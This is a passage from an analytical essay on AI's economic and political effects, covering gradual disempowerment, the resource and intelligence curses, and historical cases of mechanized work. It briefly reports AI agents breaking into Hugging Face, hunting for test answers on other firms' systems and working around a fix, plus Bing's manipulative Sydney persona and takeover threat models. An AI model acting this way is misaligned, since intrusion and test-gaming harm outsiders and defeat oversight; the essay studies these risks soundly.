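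Not everyone who compares AI with earlier technologies expects small effects. Farrell and colleagues write that the potential impact of models looks larger when they are seen as cultural technologies, since print and bureaucracy helped to remake whole societies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. He says his thesis holds "unless and until" there is some break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors in an accelerating loop.

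### What they share with the authors of AI 2027

The best-known rival to the normal-technology view is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI systems automate AI research, become far more capable than people within a few years and may then discard them. That November, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write it, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points on which they agree.

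Much of the agreement depends on what they call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. All five accept that AI is a normal technology until such systems exist, and that it would stop being one if such systems arrived within a decade. The three who wrote the scenario gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

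They also agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and that its spread through the economy is generally good. AI systems might soon match experts on most existing tests and yet still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The scenario's team expects such faults to disappear within about ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

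Their practical advice is surprisingly close to what follows from Carlsmith's argument. All five consider alignment unsolved and want every AI system treated as possibly misaligned. They would not let AI autonomously control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to follow the technology. They also warn that a rapid improvement in AI would be especially dangerous if a company kept it secret.

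These precautions mostly concern accidents and loss of control. An insurer could follow all of them and, with its auditors' approval, still dismiss its 200 assessors.

### What 2026 has overtaken

Later events have weakened some of the 2025 claims about AI's limits. Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models were no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues were. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which a card catalogue could not do. Farrell and colleagues could reply that they only denied that making models bigger would produce agency, and that developers also trained these models to complete tasks and gave them tools. That would defend the claim as worded, but it wouldn't make the break-in any less serious for Hugging Face.

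The common-ground statement also underestimated how soon AI could work alone. Its signatories expected that AI would not operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, but Anthropic's models worked for many hours at a time in the test runs that went wrong. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious for problems whose answers people can check. Kapoor and colleagues report rapid progress on such tasks and see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

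Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that even AI experts had expected slower progress. The forecasters with the best record in geopolitics made some of the largest errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measured progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75 per cent. They were grading their own predictions, but a figure below 100 per cent does not favour them.

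Faster progress in the laboratory doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. They predict slow effects on the economy, so the relevant evidence is about adoption. Their essay on government intervention replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who rejects their optimism about safety but agrees with them about jobs, because economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Such totals can hide losses in particular occupations, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention heavy job losses among translators and copywriters. Relying on economic evidence also has a practical difficulty, because by the time economists could tell from the figures that the thesis was wrong, many firms might already have reorganised around AI.

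Events tested Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misalignment more directly. They imagined a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, they wrote, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, so a system that behaved this way would never be given an important job. OpenAI's agents did show their fault during testing, when they looked for test answers on other companies' systems, which fits their argument. But staff let the test continue after a first warning. Organisations do filter out bad systems, but more slowly than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed and, in this case, only after some of the harm had fallen on outsiders.

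### If the machinery acts

The comparison with institutions may still hold if models can act, because institutions also behave somewhat like agents. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell quotes Shalizi's description of markets and bureaucracies as vast inhuman systems with a "drive" to expand. Shalizi chose "drive" because "purpose" would make them sound too much like people. A company can also own property, pursue profit for decades and lobby against laws that would restrain it. By Dung's measure it has a good deal of agency, although no single mind directs everything it does. People have some experience of controlling such agents.

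The comparison therefore still explains what a model's summary leaves out and whom that hurts. It is much less useful for understanding how the systems behave once they have tools and access. A government department whose plan is blocked may take months to try another, while OpenAI's agents quickly found a way around a fix.

Institutions also depend on the people who work in them. An order from the top of a ministry passes through officials who know local conditions, and Farrell and Shalizi think the results are often better when those officials have some freedom to adapt it. Replacing the officials with an AI agent removes that freedom unless somebody designs an equivalent.

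Earlier societies learned to restrain their social technologies. They developed libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. These restraints took long efforts by people inside and outside the institutions concerned, as Farrell and colleagues stress, and those people lived in economies that still needed their work.

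## The case that replacing people is itself the danger

Economies, governments and cultures have always needed people to run them, which gives even people without money or office some influence over them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could take this influence away step by step by doing people's work well, without any planned takeover. The obedient claims system is a small example, because the assessors lose influence although nothing has gone wrong with the software. The paper argues that enough such steps could add up to an existential catastrophe.

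Carlsmith calls AI systems aligned or misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues also apply these terms to whole societies. In their usage, a market or government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

### Six claims

Their argument has six claims, some much better supported than others.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Large systems such as markets and governments broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this | Fair for many countries today, with terrible exceptions in the past |
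| People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need their work and thought | Good historical examples, but the two influences are hard to separate |
| If the systems need people less, both influences weaken and the results drift away from what people want | Mostly analogy, above all with oil states |
| Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively | Extrapolation from cases such as addictive online content |
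| The systems are linked, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse | Real examples of such links, but no measure of their strength |
| If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and perhaps cannot even keep themselves alive | Conjecture |

The central idea in the second claim is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Customers who boycott a company influence it on purpose, while workers it can't easily replace influence it just by being able to leave. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that most people underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also means that nobody can test the idea directly.

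### An economy that needs workers and buyers

Someone in a rich city can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, whether or not they care about the customer. The customer can usually pay because somebody needs the customer's work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

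Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sums to do, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become able to do that part too. Money that now goes to workers would then go mainly to the owners of AI, although economists disagree about how far wages would fall.

Firms would have good reasons to replace people with AI. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power, and an employer pays social security contributions for people but not for software. Firms could also run short of trained staff before AI can do the job. A student who expects software to assess insurance claims in five years has little reason to learn the trade, and an insurer with the same expectation has little reason to teach it. After five years, the insurer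 has no trained staff, so it needs the software even if the software is worse than expected.

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, or even become richer, while their share of influence shrinks. If household spending doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, for instance, households' share of the economy would fall from 70 per cent to 7, and most producers would have little reason to think about them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by the usual measures. For example, households and data centres might compete for the same land and electricity until heating a flat costs more than many families can pay. Entertainment might meanwhile be almost free because AI would produce it.

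If labour's share of income collapses and nothing replaces wages, workers' share of spending necessarily falls too. It is much less certain that the rest of the economy would stop serving any human purpose, because profits go to owners, who are people with their own wishes.

### A culture that needs carriers

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas, habits, stories and values that compete to spread. A recipe spreads because people like the food. A harmful idea can also spread, by appealing to fear or vanity, but a sect that ruins all its members dies out, and a society that adopts ruinous ideas tends to lose out to its neighbours. This limits harmful ideas only loosely, since ideologies have driven people to genocide, but the limit has always existed because ideas have needed living people to carry them.

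AI systems could remove the limit by writing, selecting and passing on ideas themselves. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the texts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting were enough to make Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, behave similarly. A pattern of behaviour can therefore pass from one model to another through published text. But people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so the case is weak evidence that culture can spread without human help.

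Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and larger audiences than their predecessors, yet their cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Human art might likewise flourish in a culture that AI mostly produces. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer understand the culture around them, and systems that understood their weaknesses would steer them. This is the most speculative part of the account, since nobody knows how much the need for people to hold and spread ideas has restrained harmful ones.

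### A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need was a major reason states became more responsive to their people, and Kulveit and colleagues build on his work. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies after about two generations.

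Even a dictator who ignores voters needs police, who have friends and relatives among the population and may refuse to shoot at a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would make such refusals matter less. AI could also replace officials who interpret rules leniently, and it could draft laws too complicated for anyone to read without its help.

Relative disempowerment might look like good government. Crime and petty corruption fall, services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Under absolute disempowerment, the state treats people as a nuisance to be managed, and they cannot resist it.

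The state's interest in its workers could shrink if wages provided less of its revenue. Suppose a country has a national income of $1,000 billion and a labour share of 60 per cent, and taxes wages and profits both at 30 per cent. The government collects $180 billion from wages and $120 billion from profits, so wages provide 60 per cent of its revenue. If the labour share falls to 10 per cent and nothing else changes, the government collects $30 billion from wages and $270 billion from profits. Its revenue is still $300 billion, but only 10 per cent of it comes from wages. When the two tax rates are equal, wages' share of revenue always equals the labour share.

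The finance minister has lost no revenue, but has less reason to worry about the workers. If neglecting schools and hospitals reduced wages by a fifth, the government would have lost $36 billion before the change, or 12 per cent of its revenue. Now it would lose $6 billion, or 2 per cent. Economic growth wouldn't restore the government's dependence on wages. If national income also grew sixfold, total wages would return to their old $600 billion, but they would still provide only a tenth of the revenue.

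The government has a more immediate problem if it taxes profits at a lower rate than wages. With profits taxed at 15 per cent instead of 30, the same fall in the labour share cuts its revenue from $240 billion to $165 billion. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes a debate over this shrinking tax base, including several proposals to tax the use of AI. It also considers countries, such as the United Kingdom, that would largely buy AI from abroad. They could lose taxes on wages while much of the profit from AI went to foreign owners.

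The arithmetic shows only that the government would depend less on its workers for money, not that it would treat them worse. To argue that it would, Kulveit and colleagues rely on an analogy with states that depend on oil revenue.

### What happened in oil states

A rentier state gets much of its income from rents, such as payments for oil, instead of from taxes on its citizens' work. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government that doesn't need to tax its citizens is more independent of them, and can more easily bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed this up by reversing a famous slogan to "no representation without taxation". The political resource curse is the claim that such wealth is bad for democracy.

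A lot of evidence supports the resource curse. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed more than a decade of research and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. One analysis it cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. Crops rarely have such effects, and nobody has carefully tested why some resources do and others don't. So it is hard to know whether AI, which people build but a few companies may own, would affect governments more like oil or more like crops.

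Oil and autocracy could also occur together for unrelated reasons. To address this, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) follows individual countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. It reports that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and that many of the results even suggest a benefit.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production did so more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies captured most of the profits from oil in non-Western countries.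 Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms.

If this explanation is right, whether the analogy holds depends on who collects the profits from AI. A government that owned its AI companies, or taxed them heavily, would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. If the companies kept most of the profits, the government would not gain the same independence from its citizens, though the companies might become very powerful.

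Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, arguing that the curse, if it exists, is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the small principalities there distort the statistics through survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. When they correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse. They also point out that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite being major oil producers, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

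Much of this research is about whether oil stops autocracies from becoming democracies, but people in rich democracies need to know whether a new source of revenue could turn a democracy into an autocracy. The United States and Canada industrialised with the help of resource wealth and remained democratic. The evidence for the resource curse is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about countries where rulers are already hard to remove than to expect established democracies to fail.

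*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) tested part of the mechanism more directly, using a campaign that collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent, and political participation rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent. This is good evidence that people demand more of a say when a state starts taxing them. However, most of them had never paid a formal tax before, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would demand less of a say if a long-established tax disappeared, or whether their government would become less responsive to them.

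Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income per person. Both countries had autocratic rulers who didn't need their citizens' taxes. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is therefore wrong about Oman when it includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when they fear subversion, and base this on Oman in the 1960s and 1970s.

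A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may therefore still look after them because it fears revolt. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and still lost power in 1979. But both he and the Sultan of Oman needed human soldiers and officials. The political part of the argument about AI depends more on replacing soldiers than on replacing taxpayers, because a government that needed neither would have little to fear from its people. No government has ever ruled without human police or soldiers, so oil states are not evidence of what would happen if one did.

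### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) centre their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on a comparison of AGI to coal or oil, rather than to tools such as the plough. By AGI they mean AI that can replace human labour in general. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten the powerful through votes or revolt. If AGI brings in the money instead, the first reason disappears.

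Drago and Laine answer the common objection that teaching might be a safe job because many parents will always want a human teacher for their children. They accept that the demand would remain but ask who would pay. Many parents would have no wages, and a government that expects no income from the children's future work would have less reason to fund their education. A country that funded it anyway might fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI.

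They expect the curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so oil states have some reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, whereas AI keeps improving. AI could also take over the work of the army and the civil service. They don't think Oman's example is very reassuring, because a ruler who grants welfare out of fear of revolt can withdraw it once surveillance and drones have made revolt hopeless.

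Drago and Laine suggest watching for warning signs in where governments get their revenue. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes. They put oil's share at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. But Norway is their best example of a country that escaped the curse. It built a strong democracy before it found oil and has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund. The source of revenue can therefore show that a country is exposed to the danger, but not that its people have lost anything.

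Drago and Laine's account of incentives also gives too little weight to voting. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, and they do so partly because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine could answer that pensions are cheap enough only because other people work and pay taxes, but an economy run by AI might afford far more. The question is then whether votes still influence governments once voters no longer matter economically. Drago and Laine regard democracy as probably necessary for breaking the curse.

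Drago and Laine's view differs from gradual disempowerment in who ends up in charge. They expect the people who control AI to take most of the wealth, concentrating power in their hands, at least for a while. Kulveit and his colleagues think this could happen too, but worry that those people may also lose control. Drago and Laine give culture a much smaller part and do not base their argument on extinction. When a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* asked about this, they replied that catastrophic risks short of extinction are reason enough to act.

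### Why the three systems might fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture may not correct one another, because influence between them can work for or against the public. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion can bring down governments, but the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both governments and attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have reasons to oppose regulation, and they will have more money to oppose it if they replace more workers.

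Restoring some of people's influence in one system, such as the economy, can also weaken their influence in another, such as government. Suppose a government taxes the insurer's profits and pays the 200 former assessors a regular income. They can buy things again, so shops have a reason to serve them. But they used to help fund the government and now live on its payments, which gives it more power over them. If they protest against something it does, it can cut the payments.

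Culture raises a similar difficulty. If citizens ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials have to decide what counts as manipulation, and they may include what their critics say. Giving voters more direct control would keep officials in check, but it would also give AI systems that persuade voters more influence over the state.

These mechanisms are real, but that doesn't show they would outweigh the corrections. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising despite the industry's money. Kulveit and colleagues would say that this happened in societies that still depended on their people, so the example can't settle the matter.

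Simulations have not yet settled whether replacing people is itself the danger. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models institutions that keep reacting to visible crises while they lose the expertise to plan ahead. In the model, human capacity falls to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if institutions adopt some common safeguards. These figures depend on assumptions that still need testing, about how fast expertise disappears and how hard it is to rebuild. The model illustrates how a self-reinforcing decline could work, but it is not evidence that one will happen.

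### Slow build-up and sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, causes extinction or an irreversible decline. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until an event, perhaps one that a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

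Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals attack power grids through networks of household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but they make each other worse. People who no longer trust the news are harder to warn about an attack, for example, and an attack gives the government an excuse for more surveillance.

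Gradual disempowerment can happen without a trigger or a collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes deliberate attacks and errors, and important systems break down. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, those systems may work better than ever but no longer serve people. The difference matters for prevention because spare capacity and better security would make a collapse less likely, but a very robust economy could still do without its workers.

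Harm can also be sudden or gradual whether or not a rogue agent causes it. Carlsmith's power-seeking systems could gain control over many years, and an automated market with no goals could crash in minutes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as its historical precedent for a gradual loss of control. After traders had spent years automating the market, one large sell order and the reactions of high-speed trading programs wiped almost $1 trillion off American share values. The crash fits Kasirzadeh's account better than gradual disempowerment, because the market failed suddenly after a slow build-up. Prices also rebounded within half an hour, so the crash is not a precedent for an irreversible loss of control.

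### From lost influence to extinction

The last of the six claims has the least support. Kulveit and colleagues reason that people need a lot of land, energy and food, that AI-run industries might use these resources more profitably, and that people without influence couldn't hold on to them. They conclude that because the process would be global and permanent, it could plausibly lead to human extinction.

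But somebody or something has to want the resources. If human owners direct the AI systems, they will presumably keep themselves alive. Most other people might live in misery or die, which would be an enormous catastrophe, but some people would remain in control. Everyone loses only if the owners lose control too. AI systems might come to own property and pursue their own goals, but that danger is much more like the one Carlsmith describes. Or companies might keep trading with one another and expanding even though no person wants the result, with nobody able to stop them. Only this last possibility leads to extinction without a human tyrant or a misaligned agent, and nobody has yet described it in convincing detail.

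One historical argument is that ownership won't protect the owners. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a reasonable warning to anyone expecting shares in AI companies to guarantee permanent influence. But the comparison is limited, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and didn't starve.

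The argument for permanence is somewhat better. In the past, a regime that failed to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapsed, because it relied on those people to grow food, collect taxes and fight. With AI doing this work, a terrible regime might last much longer. That doesn't show that it would be permanent, because its rulers could still change their minds, quarrel or fall to outside enemies, and the machines could break down.

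Estimates of the probability are little more than personal judgement. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, sees a 50 per cent chance that people will go extinct by gradually ceding control to AGI. In most of these cases, he expects the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats the destruction of democratic institutions by AGI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very serious outcome. He thinks AI might equally bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

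Permanent loss need not involve anyone's death. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss of human potential if people lived as comfortably as today but could no longer direct the economy towards ends they had chosen. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on one's values. Most people have very little say in how the world economy develops now, and many might accept having even less in return for security and good health. They would be taking a considerable risk, though, because they would have no way to make the systems that supplied these keep doing so.

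## What happened when skilled work was mechanized before

Machines have taken over skilled jobs many times, though no known society has been able to do without its people's work. Historians and economists have studied what happened to the clerks who calculated tables by hand, to England's hand-loom weavers and to telephone operators in the United States. The economist Wassily Leontief also used the fate of working horses as a warning about human labour.

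### Human computers

Until the mid-twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person. Edwin Dunkin became one in August 1838, at seventeen, with a widowed mother to support. On his first day at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, he worked from eight in the morning until eight at night, filling in printed forms that broke the calculation of Mercury's positions into steps. The historian Lorraine Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* follows this kind of work from the quill pen to the punched card.

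People divided calculation into simple steps long before a machine could do it. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce about 200,000 logarithms, numbers that let people multiply by adding, to at least 14 decimal places. He had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, in which each worker performs one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew some higher mathematics reduced these to additions and subtractions, which seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic carried out.

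A technique called the method of differences made this possible. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and those gaps grow by 2 each time. To find the next square without multiplying, a worker adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25. Logarithms are less regular, but formulas that work like this come very close to them over short stretches of a table.

De Prony noticed that the workers with the most limited intelligence made the fewest mistakes. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do their job. Green's *Was Babbage's Analytical Engine an Instrument of Psychological Research?* says he built a small working model of his Difference Engine in 1822, but by 1833 he had received more than £17,000 from the government and still had no full-scale machine. He also never finished his more ambitious Analytical Engine, which would have taken its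 instructions from punched cards. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian engineer who described the design in 1842, thought it could replace de Prony's middle tier too, though he insisted that it was "not a thinking being, but simply an automaton". Babbage could design a substitute for human workers without a theory of how people think, because de Prony had already reduced their work to steps that required no judgement.

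Calculating machines spread slowly. The Arithmometer, which a French businessman invented in 1820, sold only 500 units between 1821 and 1865. The British Nautical Almanac, which publishes tables for navigators, began to use calculating machines only around 1930. Daston finds that the machines changed the mental effort and moved it to other people long before anything removed it. Before the machines, the Almanac's superintendent could tell one man to "do the moon transit" and collect the results four or five months later. With them, the same job took six or seven people and 100 to 120 sets of written instructions. Preparing work for the machines and their operators made up 20 or 30 per cent of the whole calculation. The new methods were still at least 20 per cent cheaper, mainly because the new staff cost less to employ.

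The Almanac's outside workers lost out when the office gave their work to lower-paid juniors. The outside workers included retired staff, clergymen and teachers, many of whom calculated at home and earned good money for it. The juniors included about half a dozen unmarried women who had passed an examination. Operating the machines was still hard work. At a French railway that used similar equipment, the head of accounting thought that nobody could punch cards for more than six and a half hours a day, or for more than fourteen days in a row each month.

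Daston has no series of wages or jobs, so we can't tell how long the outside workers were worse off. Much of the evidence also comes from managers who were asking for money. Still, the evidence does show that an occupation can survive the first machines that do its central task. People and calculating machines worked side by side from about 1870 until at least the early 1960s, and Daston suspects the machines may even have increased the number of people involved. Insurers, railways and census offices came to depend on the machines and on staff who knew how to divide a problem between machines and people. Electronic computers then took over most of the remaining work. An insurer that buys an AI claims system may likewise keep some assessors to prepare files and check results, but that work may not last either.

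### Hand-loom weavers

Cotton is spun into yarn and then woven into cloth, and machines took over the spinning first. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s but only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn created more work for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and required little equipment, so thousands of people, including many former spinners, took it up at home. The years from about 1780 to 1800 were a golden age for hand-loom weavers. David Ricardo probably formed his early belief that machinery helps workers by watching this boom.

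As Cartwright had guessed, plain weaving consists largely of a few repeated movements. The boom ended as factories gradually filled with machines that could repeat them. Within a few decades, several hundred thousand hand weavers lost their trade to a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less than the weavers once had and worked in dangerous conditions. The buying power of hand weavers' wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

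The power loom can't explain all of the fall in weavers' wages. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves describe weaving as a cottage industry until around 1820, so wages had collapsed before factories did most of the weaving. The many people who had joined the trade in its good years probably helped push pay down, and competition from factories then kept it from recovering.

Historians give different reasons why so many weavers stayed. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, emphasises that they could choose their own hours at home and were very reluctant to give this up, even when they earned little. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise that they had few other options and little power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law did not let workers bargain collectively. Some weavers and other textile workers broke machines, but the machines kept spreading.

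Merchants soon had good reasons not to go back to cottage weavers. *The Industrial Revolution* explains that a factory owner could promise a delivery date, whereas an employer of cottage weavers could not tell within two or three weeks when the cloth would come back. Cloth buyers also came to depend on mechanized weaving. By 1902 an American weaver tending seven or eight power looms produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a hand weaver had a century earlier. People could have returned to hand looms, but most would have been able to afford far fewer clothes.

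### Engels' pause

British wages in general did badly, not only the weavers'. For decades, output per worker grew while average wages hardly rose. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 published an account of English workers who stayed poor while their employers grew rich.

| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of the average real wage, per year |
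|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

At these rates, output per worker rose by about a fifth in the thirty years after 1800, while the average worker's real wage did not rise. Owners of capital received most of the difference. Profits grew from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth, while the labour share fell from about 60 per cent to about half. Wages then grew faster than output. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent, and by about 1900 the labour share had returned to its old level.

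Allen explains both why wages lagged behind output and why they later caught up with its growth through investment. New technology needed a lot of capital, including machines and houses for the growing towns, and employers could not easily use extra workers instead. Because capital was scarce, its owners made high profits. They reinvested part of these, and by the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. Allen's model, built on these assumptions, reproduces the timing of this change, which supports his explanation because he did not put the timing in. The model also matches how wages, profits and rents divided national income in 1770 and 1860, but that proves little because he built those shares into it.

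If this explanation is correct, the pause ended because the new capital needed workers. Investment in machines that needed almost no workers would not have helped wages in the same way.

Historians disagree about how long wages stagnated, and whether they did at all. The economic historian Gregory Clark calculates that wages grew faster than Allen's figures show and that the economy grew more slowly, which would mean that manual workers gained more than other people did. Allen finds neither calculation convincing. Others accept that wages stagnated but blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. In Allen's table, wages are flat only from 1800 to 1830, though they lagged behind output from about 1780 to 1840. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers shared widely in the gains only after about 1850. A weaver who lost his livelihood at thirty in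 1815 would have been 55 in 1840 and 65 in 1850, so the choice of date would have made little difference to him.

### Telephone operators

The machine's effect on the weavers is hard to separate from everything else that was happening at the time. The American telephone network offers much cleaner evidence because it switched to machines one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these switches to track what happened to the women who connected calls by hand, and to the younger women who might have followed them into the job.

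In 1920 telephone operators made up about 2 per cent of working women in the United States. Most were young, white and born in America, and the main telephone company, AT&T, did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T mechanized this work mainly because it became harder as the network grew. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers has to be able to connect almost 50 million different pairs.

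Mechanizing telephone exchanges split the operator's job. Callers took over part of it by turning a dial that sent electrical pulses down the line, and switches at the exchange used the pulses to complete the connection. Human operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Preparing for a changeover took two or three years, but the changeover itself took a few minutes.

AT&T's regional companies each decided when to convert to dial telephones, and very similar towns sometimes converted years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get them until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compare 261 small and medium-sized cities that converted by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. Before conversion, trends in jobs and marriages were similar in both groups, which makes it more likely that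 the dial caused the later differences. In the cities that converted, the number of young women working as operators fell almost immediately by 50 to 80 per cent.

To learn what happened to women already in the job, Feigenbaum and Gross looked for them in the census ten years later. Most had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees from a public genealogy website to trace them. They compared each operator with similar working women from her own neighbourhood, then compared cities that had converted with cities that had not. The table gives the effect of conversion a decade later, in percentage points.

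| Operator's age at the first census | Still an operator in the telephone industry | In any paid work |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 5 lower | 3 to 4 lower, but uncertain |
| 21–25 | 7 to 8 lower | about 3 lower, but uncertain |
| 26 and over | 12 to 14 lower | about 7 lower |

These effects look small partly because many operators would have left anyway. Turnover was as high as 40 per cent a year, and many women stopped working when they married. Older operators lost most because they were the most likely to have made a career of the job. Those who still had jobs ten years later were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than they could otherwise have expected. A government survey covered 78 women who had lost their jobs to mechanization. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33, while the survey recorded no job for the remaining 27.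 Many of those who found work had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

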